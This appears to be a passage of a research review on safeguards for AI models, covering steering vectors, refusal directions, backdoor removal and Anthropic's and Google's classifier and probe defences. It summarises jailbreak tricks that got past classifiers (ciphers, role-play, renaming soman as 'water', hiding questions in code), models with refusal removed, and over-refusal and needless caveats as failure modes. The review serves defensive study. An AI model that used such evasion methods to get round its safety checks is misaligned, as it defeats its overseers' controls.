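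Robert, Weiblen and colleagues (2024), in *Slips of the tongue in patients with Gilles de la Tourette syndrome*, repeated the task with 19 people who had Tourette syndrome, a condition that can include involuntary swearing, and 23 who did not. Both groups made fewer taboo slips than neutral ones, and the groups did not differ significantly, although the researchers had expected the patients to be worse at suppressing taboo slips. After the prompt to speak, taboo and neutral pairs produced different brain signals only in the patients. This could mean the patients use extra control to get the same result. The study provides little evidence about involuntary swearing itself, because only three of the 19 patients had ever had that symptom.

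Brain scans implicate more than one region in holding back taboo words. Gauvin and Hartsuiker cite a study in which taboo trials increased activity in the right inferior frontal gyrus, a region that seems to help people inhibit actions. The same region is active when people stop themselves from naming a letter aloud. *Predictive Coding and Internal Error Correction in Speech Production* used tongue twisters that tend to produce taboo words, and links internal correction to the left posterior middle temporal gyrus. The brain may suppress a taboo word much as it suppresses a movement, or it may correct the speech plan while forming it. The two tasks may also engage different mechanisms.

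The word-pair task resembles a jailbreak in that earlier text makes an unwanted output likely and the speaker has to resist it. The results support the idea that a check can screen for inappropriate content separately from other errors. The human check also adapts to the situation. For example, slips usually form real words, but Gauvin and Hartsuiker report that this tendency disappears when the whole task uses nonsense words. A developer can similarly adapt a gate by changing its threshold for each product.

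The comparison with people is limited because participants in the experiments want to avoid the embarrassing word and all see the same fixed list, whereas the author of a jailbreak wants the harmful answer and can rewrite the prompt after each failure. A person's inner check also seems to work on an already planned phrase, while a language model generates one token at a time and may have no complete sentence for software to inspect.

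### A race between acting and stopping

Psychologists use the stop-signal task to measure how late a person can still cancel an action. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which a person presses a left or right key to match an arrow. On a quarter of the trials, "XX" replaces the arrow after a short delay, and the person must try not to press either key.

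Logan and Cowan's race model of 1984 treats each of these trials as a race between two processes. The arrow starts one that leads to the key press, and the stop signal starts another that cancels it. The person withholds the response if

$$T_{\text{go}} > D + T_{\text{stop}}$$

where $T_{\text{go}}$ is the time from the arrow to the key press, $D$ is the delay before the stop signal and $T_{\text{stop}}$ is the time needed to stop. Suppose the response takes 500 milliseconds and stopping takes 220. If the signal comes at 200 milliseconds, the stopping process finishes at 420, and the person doesn't press the key. If the signal comes at 300, stopping would finish at 520, which is too late. The last useful moment for a signal is just before 280 milliseconds.

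Response times vary from trial to trial, so the model predicts the probability that a stop fails. *Inseparability of Go and Stop in Inhibitory Control* explains that the share of failed stops equals the share of responses that would finish before $D + T_{\text{stop}}$. If response times follow a bell curve with an average of 500 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 100, a stop signal at 200 milliseconds fails on about 21% of trials and one at 300 fails on about 58%.

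A successful stop produces no response to time, so researchers infer the stopping time. The software adjusts the delay between the go signal and the stop signal, often in steps of 50 milliseconds, lengthening it after each success and shortening it after each failure until the person fails about half the time. If this happens at a delay of 280 milliseconds and the median response takes 500 milliseconds, the stopping time is about 220 milliseconds.

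Verbruggen and colleagues point out that people sometimes press the key even when the stop signal appears at the same moment as the arrow. The stopping process evidently never began on those trials, so its speed made no difference. The classic model also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the going and stopping processes don't affect each other. Strong dependence between them makes the estimated stopping time unreliable, and *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm* develops versions of the model that allow for this dependence.

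People can also hold back speech. Zarges describes an experiment by Slevc and Ferreira in which people named pictures unless they got a signal to stop. The signal came at least 300 milliseconds after the picture, when they had probably finished planning the word, but they still stopped on many trials. Stopping was harder when the signal was a word that sounded like the picture's name.

There is normally no such race in a language model, because the software can't draw the next token until the check has finished. A slow check makes the user wait but doesn't let a harmful token through. Few people could hold back each word until they were sure of it.

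The race returns when detection comes late. Suppose a chatbot displays 50 tokens a second while a guard model reads along, and the guard needs 0.4 seconds to recognise a harmful phrase. By then, the user will have seen another 20 tokens. Holding back the latest 40 tokens, as the rewriting system CARE does, gives the guard 0.8 seconds, which is enough to catch the phrase before it is displayed. In the formula, this buffer lengthens $T_{\text{go}}$. A similar race occurs when an agent sends emails while a separate monitor reviews its actions. The monitor has to stop a harmful email before it goes out, because it can't be recalled afterwards.

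The trials on which stopping never begins are the better warning for developers because they correspond to attacks that a gate fails to detect. Neither a faster check nor a longer buffer helps with those attacks.

### Steering a picture as it forms

Most diffusion image generators start from random noise and remove it over several dozen steps. At each step, a network estimates the noise in the current picture, and the software subtracts part of that estimate. The user's prompt affects the estimate, so the picture gradually comes to match the prompt.

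Guidance strengthens that effect. The software runs the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_0 + s\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_0)$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ is the noise estimate without the prompt, $\epsilon_p$ is the estimate with it, and $s$ is the guidance strength. Real noise estimates have thousands of entries, but in a two-entry example where $\epsilon_0$ is (1, 1), $\epsilon_p$ is (2, 2) and $s$ is 3, the guided estimate is (4, 4).

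*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) uses the same arithmetic to steer a picture away from inappropriate content. The developer writes a text that describes what the picture should not contain, such as violence or nudity, and the network makes a third estimate, $\epsilon_u$, from that text. In simplified form, the software then computes

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_0 + s\,\big[(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_0) - \mu \odot (\epsilon_u - \epsilon_0)\big]$$

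The list $\mu$ sets the strength of the correction for each entry. It acts as a gate because it is zero where the prompt doesn't seem to be leading towards the unwanted content. Suppose $\epsilon_u$ is (1, 2) in the example and both entries of $\mu$ are 1. The unwanted text changes only the second entry, and the new estimate is (4, 1). The prompt keeps its full effect on the first entry but loses it on the second.

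*Safe Latent Diffusion* shows that Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, can produce inappropriate images even when the prompt mentions nothing inappropriate, so a prompt filter can't prevent all of them. To measure the problem, the paper introduces I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts written by real users, each with scores from three automatic detectors of inappropriate content. In tests on I2P, the paper's method suppressed such content. Prompts from real users reflect everyday use better than prompts that researchers invent, but most of these users were presumably not trying to defeat a safeguard, so I2P is a weaker test of deliberate attacks.

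The safety correction's third estimate raises the number of network runs for a 50-step picture from 100, with ordinary guidance, to 150. The correction can remove only what the network associates with the developer's description, so it misses any kind of harm that the description leaves out.

Anyone who runs an open image generator on their own computer can delete the few lines of code that apply the correction. A later approach, concept erasure, makes the safeguard harder to remove by editing the network's weights so that it no longer generates the unwanted content well. Because the change is permanent, users can't switch the safeguard off for legitimate purposes, such as medical illustration.

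The closest method for text is DExperts, which adds the difference between two models' logits in much the same way. The success of one method is some evidence for the other, because both rely on a contrast between wanted and unwanted content and leave the output unchanged where there is no contrast. But a diffusion model revises the whole picture at every step, so later steps can correct earlier mistakes, while most language models can't change a token after sampling it unless the software rewinds and tries again. The comparison should fit diffusion language models better, because they fill in many tokens at once.

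Harm is also often easier to detect in a picture than in text. A detector can recognise nudity from the picture alone, but a list of chemicals may be harmless in a school lesson and dangerous in answer to another question.

### A speed limit that depends on the distance

Control engineers can sometimes prove that a machine will stay safe. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016), whose main application is cars, defines a machine as safe if it always stays within a set of permitted states once it starts there. A state is everything that matters about the machine at a given moment, such as its position and speed.

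A control barrier function $b(x)$ measures how far state $x$ is from being unsafe. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. For a robot moving towards a wall at position 10, a natural choice is the remaining distance, $b(x) = 10 - x$.

A separate controller, which knows only the task, proposes a command $u_{\text{nom}}$. The safety filter then finds the permitted command closest to it. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in simpler notation is

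$$u^* = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{nom}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \dot b(x, u) \ge -k\, b(x)$$

Here $\dot b(x, u)$ is the rate at which the remaining room changes under command $u$, and $k$ is a positive number the engineer chooses. The condition lets the robot use up its room quickly when it has plenty, but only slowly near the edge.

In the example, the command is the robot's speed $u$, so the distance to the wall shrinks at rate $u$. The condition becomes $-u \ge -k(10 - x)$, or $u \le k(10 - x)$. With $k = 1$, the speed may not exceed the distance left. At position 8, the filter reduces a commanded speed of 5 to 2. The table shows how the filter handles two commands.

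| Position | Highest speed allowed | Commanded speed 5 becomes | Commanded speed 1.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the controller keeps commanding a speed of 5, the robot slows down continuously. Starting from position 8, it is 0.74 from the wall after one second and 0.10 after three, and it never reaches the wall. A larger $k$ makes the filter intervene later. With $k = 3$, the robot can still move at 5 at position 8, but it must then slow down more sharply. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, see this adjustability as an advantage over older filters, which typically intervene only at the edge of the safe set.

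The proof holds only if someone knows how each command changes the state and the calculation keeps up with the machine. A robot at position 8 that updated its speed only once a second, with $k = 3$, would travel at 5 for a full second and hit the wall. Wabersich and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that outside disturbances, such as gusts of wind, stay within a known limit. They offer a faster version that uses a learned approximation, but the guarantee applies only to the exact calculation.

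Sometimes a machine cannot carry out any command that the safety rules permit. If the robot's motor could not run slower than 3, it could not obey the limit of 2 at position 8. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows when one class of machines can satisfy both the safety rules and the limits of their motors.

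A filter can also keep a machine safe but prevent it from doing its task. If a robot's goal lies directly behind a pillar, the controller commands it to go straight ahead, the filter cancels the forward movement, and the robot may stay in front of the pillar forever. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, as well as cases in which the filtered machine loops endlessly or keeps drifting further away. The nearest equivalent in a chatbot is over-refusal, which breaks no safety rule but doesn't help the user.

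### What text lacks

Like a robot's safety filter, activation capping makes the smallest change needed to satisfy a limit, in this case keeping an activation's component above a floor. It also guarantees that the limit holds, at every layer and token where the software applies it. But the floor limits an internal number, and the model can still produce harmful answers when that number is above the floor.

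A robot's safety guarantee is meaningful because a sensor can measure the physical quantity it depends on, such as the distance to a wall. Nobody has a comparable measure for harmful text. A probe or a guard model can score each unfinished answer, and a filter could keep that score above zero, but the proof would cover only the score, as with Ji and colleagues' proof for language models. Distance sensors also make errors, but engineers can usually test how large those errors are. People who write jailbreaks search for wordings that are scored wrongly, and there is no known limit on how unusual a prompt can be, so the assumption of bounded disturbances isn't justified for text.

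The principle of least change is also less suitable for text. A robot that slows from 5 to 2 is as safe as the rule requires. But the smallest edit that brings weapon instructions just under a harm threshold might remove only one step, which a determined reader could fill in. For a clearly dangerous request, a large change such as a refusal is often better.

The engineering approach fits better where an AI agent's actions have measurable limits. A developer can specify that an agent may pay only approved accounts, spend at most a fixed sum each day or change files only in one folder. Ordinary software can check each limit before the agent acts, however persuasive the text that led to the action. These checks do not catch dangerous advice in the agent's written reply.

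## What else changes when a model is steered?

Developers build a steering vector to change one behaviour, but a model uses the same activations for everything it does. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé III (2026) test for three side effects. A vector might damage unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic. It might change behaviour closely related to its target. Or it might leave that related behaviour intact on ordinary inputs but weaken it on unusual or hostile ones.

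### Steering against over-refusal

The main experiment was meant to make models answer harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The related behaviour was refusing requests that really are harmful, and the hostile inputs were harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt in front.

Goyal and Daumé III compared five methods. The first three were a difference in means, the weights of a linear probe, and ReFT-r1, the trained vector from AxBench. The fourth was a vector trained only to make the desired answers more probable. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, finds one direction for over-refusal and another for justified refusal. It subtracts the part they share from the over-refusal direction, then removes the remaining direction from the model's activations.

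They fitted each method on 256 examples. In the main comparison, these included harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the vector wouldn't simply promote compliance. They chose the steering strength that best separated harmless-sounding requests from plainly harmful ones, without using jailbreaks. The table shows percentages before and after steering with the difference in means. Llama Guard 2 classified answers as safe or unsafe, and the jailbreak column combines 25 jailbreak prompts with 100 harmful requests.

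| Model | Harmless-sounding requests answered | General knowledge | Harmful requests handled safely | Jailbreaks handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 92 | 55 → 48 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84 → 94 | 62 → 59 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 → 100 | 49 → 50 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 → 81 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

The other methods had similar effects. Safety on plainly harmful requests mostly changed by a few points, and the largest drop was 10. With a jailbreak added, every method made every model less safe, by 5 to 30 points. Goyal and Daumé III report the losses for Llama-3.1-8B as 35% to 55% because they measure them relative to the starting rate. Partial orthogonalisation, which is designed to protect justified refusals, still reduced safety by 9 to 25 points.

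Steering clearly damaged unrelated abilities in only one case. The vector trained only on wanted answers cut Qwen's general-knowledge score from 62% to 33% and its maths score from 19% to 2%. The 7-point fall for Llama-3.1-8B in the table was not statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed modest damage elsewhere.

Goyal and Daumé III observe that the methods that most reduced over-refusal were often the ones that most weakened jailbreak resistance. The pattern doesn't hold between models. Llama-3.2-3B had the largest gains in the first column and lost 8 to 15 points of jailbreak resistance, while Llama-3.1-8B gained at most 10 points and lost 19 to 30.

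The same kind of failure appeared in a second experiment, which steered models to trust a supplied document over their own memory. The steered models could still answer from memory when there was no document, but irrelevant or misleading text distracted them more easily.

A plot of activations from one layer of Qwen, reduced to two dimensions, offers a possible explanation for the jailbreak result. Harmful requests with a jailbreak in front lay close to harmless ones, so a vector that pushes harmless-looking activations towards compliance would push the disguised requests the same way. A two-dimensional plot of one layer can't prove this, but it fits what a jailbreak is supposed to do.

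### What carries over to steering towards refusal

A safety vector usually pushes in the opposite direction, so it should not weaken jailbreak resistance. But jailbreaks probably still resemble harmless requests inside the model, and if they do, a push strong enough to make the model refuse jailbreaks will also make it refuse many harmless requests. In the TRACE comparison, for example, the always-on refusal vector stopped every attack but made the model refuse nearly everything.

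To run these tests on a refusal vector, a developer would need a different related behaviour and different unusual inputs. The related behaviour would be answering harmless requests that contain alarming words, which XSTest covers. The unusual inputs would be oddly framed harmless requests, such as a novelist asking the model to stay in character as a smuggler and describe a harbour at night. A steered model could do well on XSTest's short questions and still refuse the novelist. The training data for CLEAR, the gated adapter, included harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks, and similar prompts would make a suitable test set for these unusual inputs.

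### Harmless traits and weaker refusals

Developers also steer models towards traits that have nothing to do with safety, such as openness. If $\hat r$ is the refusal direction, adding a trait vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$ changes the activation's component along it to

$$h' \cdot \hat r = h \cdot \hat r + \alpha\,(v \cdot \hat r)$$

If the trait vector $v$ points partly against the refusal direction $\hat r$, the last term is negative and steering moves the model away from refusing. Suppose $\hat r$ is (0, 1), $v$ is (3, −1), and a harmful request's activation is (2, 3). Adding $v$ at strength 1 gives (5, 2), so the component along the refusal direction falls by a third, from 3 to 2.

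Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, measured how steering affects responses to harmful requests in six open chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built trait vectors by contrastive activation addition and tested each model with and without simple jailbreaks. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

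A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of how steering towards it affected jailbreaks. Steering towards openness generally made models easier to jailbreak, as one might guess, but steering towards coordinating with other AIs made them harder. The vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction was a much better predictor. On the jailbreak with the clearest effect, it accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in every model above 3 billion parameters, but it had no predictive value in the 3-billion-parameter model.

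The relationship was also steeper in larger models. At a similarity of −0.1, attack success rose by about 13 points per unit of steering strength in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and about 19 points in the 32-billion-parameter one. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap. But their formula doesn't scale the vectors to a common length, so longer vectors in the larger models may explain some of the difference.

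To find out whether the overlap causes the damage, they subtracted it:

$$v_\perp = v - (v \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

In the example, this turns (3, −1) into (3, 0), which leaves the refusal component unchanged. In the real models with more than 3 billion parameters, it reduced the average change in attack success by only about 15% to 25%. So the overlap with this one direction is an excellent warning sign, but it explains only a small part of the mechanism. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, of which they removed one, and that later layers may recreate the push after the software removes it.

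*Steering Externalities* (2026) locates much of the damage in the first few tokens, which usually settle whether a model refuses. Its steering vectors came from harmless data, such as example answers in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. Steering towards a format makes some openings more probable and refusals less probable. In the lock-picking example, suppose "The" suits the format and steering raises its logit from 0 to 3. The probability of "Sorry" then falls from 0.24 to 0.09, although its own logit hasn't changed. An answer that opens with "The" can still turn harmful later.

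Steering a model in a random direction can weaken its refusals. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving harmful requests to open models from several families. The share of harmful answers rose from 0% to between 1% and 13%, according to the paper's 2026 conference version. Steering with harmless features from a sparse autoencoder had a comparable effect.

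Overlap with a single refusal direction can hardly explain this. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 1/64 to any given direction. More likely, a large enough steering vector in any direction disrupts the computation behind refusal. Korznikov and colleagues used vectors that were large compared with the activations, so a product that steers more weakly may see much less of the effect.

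All of this damage is accidental. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also steer it away from refusing on purpose.

### Trying to switch off a planted behaviour

Some developers hope to use steering against behaviour that someone has hidden in a model, such as a backdoor. A backdoor is planted during training and appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, like a particular word. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters.

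They worried that someone who removes a model's refusal direction and uploads the result could also add a backdoor without the people who download it noticing. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, have "abliterated" in their names, which means that their refusal direction has been removed. Individuals upload most of them.

Anthropic had earlier found that simple probes could detect when a model with a backdoor was about to misbehave. Harabor and colleagues steered along a direction built from the six questions in that work, but it did no better than random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor doesn't know the trigger.

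The probe direction may have failed because it didn't detect these backdoors. Anthropic had warned that the probe's signal could depend partly on how its researchers planted the backdoors, and other people plant them differently. Or the direction may have been good for detection but useless for control, as happened with the difference in means in AxBench and a rejected candidate in CounterSteer.

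Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage visible in a model's written answers. Each question requires only one correct letter. In a 300-token answer, each odd word becomes part of the context for the words that follow, so small disturbances can build up. General-knowledge scores like those in the over-refusal experiment are therefore weak evidence that a steered model still writes well, although Goyal and Daumé III also checked fluency and maths problems with written working.

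### Strength, prompts and models

Steering at high strengths makes the text incoherent, which can look like safety. As Korznikov and colleagues increased the strength of steering in random directions, harmful answers became more common at first. They then became rarer because the models stopped making sense and the judge counted nonsense as safe.

Below that point, the effect of one vector still varies a great deal from prompt to prompt. Li and colleagues recount earlier studies in which steering had highly variable effects, carried over poorly to new kinds of prompt and often did nothing. It also worked less well when researchers steered several behaviours at once. An average can hide the variation between prompts. If steering makes a model refuse ten more harmful requests out of a hundred, the model may have started refusing twenty and stopped refusing ten others.

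Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, show how much the side effects depend on the attack. They used vectors to steer three models towards power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). In Qwen2.5-14B, at the highest strength they tried, these vectors raised attack success by 5 points on plain harmful requests and by 48 points on AutoDAN's jailbreaks. A developer who tested only plain requests would have missed most of the increase in attack success.

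The models also differed in how they responded to reversing the steering vector. In the two Qwen models, steering weakened refusal mostly in one direction, and reversing the vector usually strengthened it. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering in either direction made some jailbreaks more successful. A simple push along a refusal direction can't explain this, but a more general disturbance could, and so could the kind of uneven response to steering strength that Hewitt demonstrated. A developer who finds a harmful side effect therefore can't assume that reversing the vector will remove it.

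### More refusals and more caveats

Trait vectors can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In the Qwen models, Li and colleagues found that a vector against LGBTQ rights, which pointed partly along the refusal direction, sharply increased these refusals, while a self-awareness vector that pointed against that direction reduced them. The same overlap affects how the model responds to jailbreaks, so it is hard to reduce either jailbreaks or needless refusals without increasing the other. The constitutional adapters, which worked best against long attacks, also caused extra refusals and reduced coding ability.

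A steered model may answer a question but pad the answer with needless caveats, such as a warning about knives at the start of a recipe. A judge that sorts answers only into refusals and non-refusals will not detect this padding. SafeDecoding probably had a similar effect on Llama 2, where many apparent refusals seem to have been apologies followed by an answer. Researchers could measure the padding directly by counting caveats or by having people compare steered and unsteered answers side by side.

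### Gates, smaller strengths and constraints

People who favour steering reply that developers can gate the vector, applying it only when a request looks harmful. *AlphaSteer* instead makes the push itself close to zero for ordinary requests. For a trait vector, a developer would want the reverse, a gate that turns steering off when a request looks harmful. A jailbreak that got past this gate would still reach the steered model, whose refusals are weaker.

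Reducing the steering strength is simpler. In Li and Kasneci's results for Llama, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 cut the average rise in attack success from 11 points to 2. In Qwen2.5-14B, the same change cut the rise only from 18 points to 8. Lower strength also weakens the trait being steered, so a developer has to decide how much of that trait the product needs.

The most promising reply is to put limits on side effects into the fitting of the vector. Li and Kasneci start with a finished trait vector and search for a single direction $d$, of length 1, to remove from it:

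$$\min_{d}\; L_{\text{safety}} \quad \text{such that} \quad L_{\text{effect}} \le \varepsilon, \quad L_{\text{refusal}} \le 0$$

$L_{\text{safety}}$ measures how much steering lowers the probability of words like "cannot" on harmful requests. $L_{\text{effect}}$ measures how far the new vector's output has moved from the original vector's on prompts that bring out the trait, and $\varepsilon$ is the most movement the developer will accept. $L_{\text{refusal}}$ measures how much steering raises the probability of refusal words on harmless requests. During the search, the software increases a limit's weight whenever the current direction breaks it and reduces the weight once the direction satisfies it.

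The method, also called CAST, is unrelated to Lee and colleagues' gate of the same name. The table shows attack success rates under this method and under the simpler remedy of removing the known refusal direction, averaged over three traits and seven kinds of prompt.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original trait vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
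| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

On average, the corrected vectors kept 88% of their intended effect in Qwen2.5-14B and had slightly more effect than the original vectors in the other two models. Refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model. When Li and Kasneci dropped one of their two limits, the one on false refusals, for one Llama vector, refusals of harmless requests rose by 13 points. When they dropped both limits, refusals rose by 50 points. Removing more than one direction did not help. With two removed, attack success on Qwen2.5-7B fell slightly further, but the trait lost more than half its strength.

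This seems to conflict with the over-refusal experiment, where including harmful examples in the fitting data did not protect against jailbreaks. One difference is that Goyal and Daumé III used only plain harmful requests as those examples, while Li and Kasneci also included three simple jailbreaks. The protection then extended to GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, which were not used in the fitting. Goyal and Daumé III doubted that fitting on known jailbreaks would help against new ones, but these results are some evidence that it can.

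The targets also differed. Power-seeking and self-awareness aren't necessarily connected to refusal, so a vector can lose its refusal component and still steer those traits. A vector against over-refusal has to reduce refusal in some cases, so less of its refusal component can be safely removed. Li and Kasneci also chose the three traits that respond most reliably to steering, in models of at most 14 billion parameters. A vector with a weaker or more erratic effect might be harder to separate from its side effects.

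## What has happened when companies used these methods in their products?

Nearly all the steering results come from experiments on open models. Companies publish much less about the safeguards in their own products, and they mostly describe detection. Once a detector flags a request, a company can steer the model so that it answers differently, block the answer, or reroute the request to another model. Of these, only steering is an inference-time intervention as defined here, and it is the least documented.

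### Response steering

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a practice called response steering. Anthropic monitors conversations with Claude as they happen, using classifiers that are themselves Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations. If a classifier flags a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the software can add instructions to Claude's system prompt before Claude answers. Anthropic stops Claude from answering altogether only in a narrow set of cases.

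This amounts to a conditional safety instruction. Most harmless conversations never contain it, so it can be stricter than a permanent one. But users can still try to argue the model out of following it, and it may have less effect in a long conversation, as other system-prompt instructions do. Anthropic gave no figures for how often response steering adds instructions or how often they change the answer.

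### Classifiers that block

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a safeguard that blocks harmful content using two classifiers, one that checks the user's prompt and another that checks Claude's answer. To train them, researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. Claude then used the list to generate example prompts and answers, including some in other languages and some in the style of known jailbreaks.

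The researchers tried 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that could have been due to chance. They also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

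People who can adapt their attacks are a harder test. Over two months, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours searching an earlier prototype for a universal jailbreak, which is a single method that gets detailed answers to a whole list of forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

Anthropic then put a model guarded by classifiers online for a week in February 2025 and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge in total. Four of them got past all eight in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak. Successful tricks included ciphers, role-play and replacing the name of the nerve agent soman with "water". The demo was easier to break than a product would be, because it graded each answer for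 the attacker and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

### A probe in front of the classifier

Later attackers exploited the fact that one classifier read the prompt and another read the answer. They scattered a forbidden question through a computer program and had Claude reassemble it, or told Claude to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. This made the system harder to break but took 50% more compute to run, so they looked for a detector that needed little compute to run before the classifier.

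They settled on a linear probe on Claude's own activations. At each token $t$, the software joins the activations from all the layers into one long list $\psi_t$ and computes a score:

$$z_t = W \cdot \psi_t + b$$

Training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$, and a higher score means that harm is more likely. Claude already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

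One odd token could set off such a probe, so during training they average the scores over 16 tokens. If one token scores 5 and the other fifteen score −3, the average is −2.5 and the probe stays quiet. A harder problem is that the training labels apply to whole conversations. A harmful conversation often starts innocently, and ordinary training would teach the probe to suspect innocent openings. They therefore weight the training error at each position by

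$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. If an opening scores −2 and a later passage scores 2, their weights are about 0.02 and 0.98. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless at almost no penalty.

In the finished system, the probe reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The software combines the two scores:

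$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. At that rate, about 50 of every 100,000 exchanges would end in a refusal. The probe can often flag harmless exchanges without causing many refusals because the second stage clears about 99% of what the probe flags.

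The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Added computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
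| One classifier for both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up only about four serious jailbreaks, and at the third system's rate about two, so finding only one could be partly luck. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the last system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme had found one for the third system either, but experts working outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

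Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for a wider audience, reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from the 0.38% measured in 2025 to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% in the table, and the two middle systems refused less than the last one. The summary also treats the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts everything the system flagged, which presumably included some real misuse.

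The probe serves the same purpose as the gates that researchers put in front of steering vectors, but a positive result stops the answer instead of changing how the model writes it. Cunningham and colleagues mention feeding the classifier's signal into token sampling as future work.

### Google's probes and long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only what the user sends, not Gemini's answers.

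Long prompts were the main difficulty. A simple probe averages its scores over all the tokens, and a short attack hardly changes that average. If 100 tokens in a 100,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.99. Taking the highest score instead gives 5, but a long harmless prompt is also more likely to contain a high-scoring token. One probe that used the highest score flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, whose average length was over 900,000 tokens. The design that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

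The table compares it with the simple probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to classify the same requests.

| Test | Averaging probe | Window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks built up over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
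| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The window probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. Passing the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either had alone, though the error ranges were wide. The last row shows a serious weakness, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

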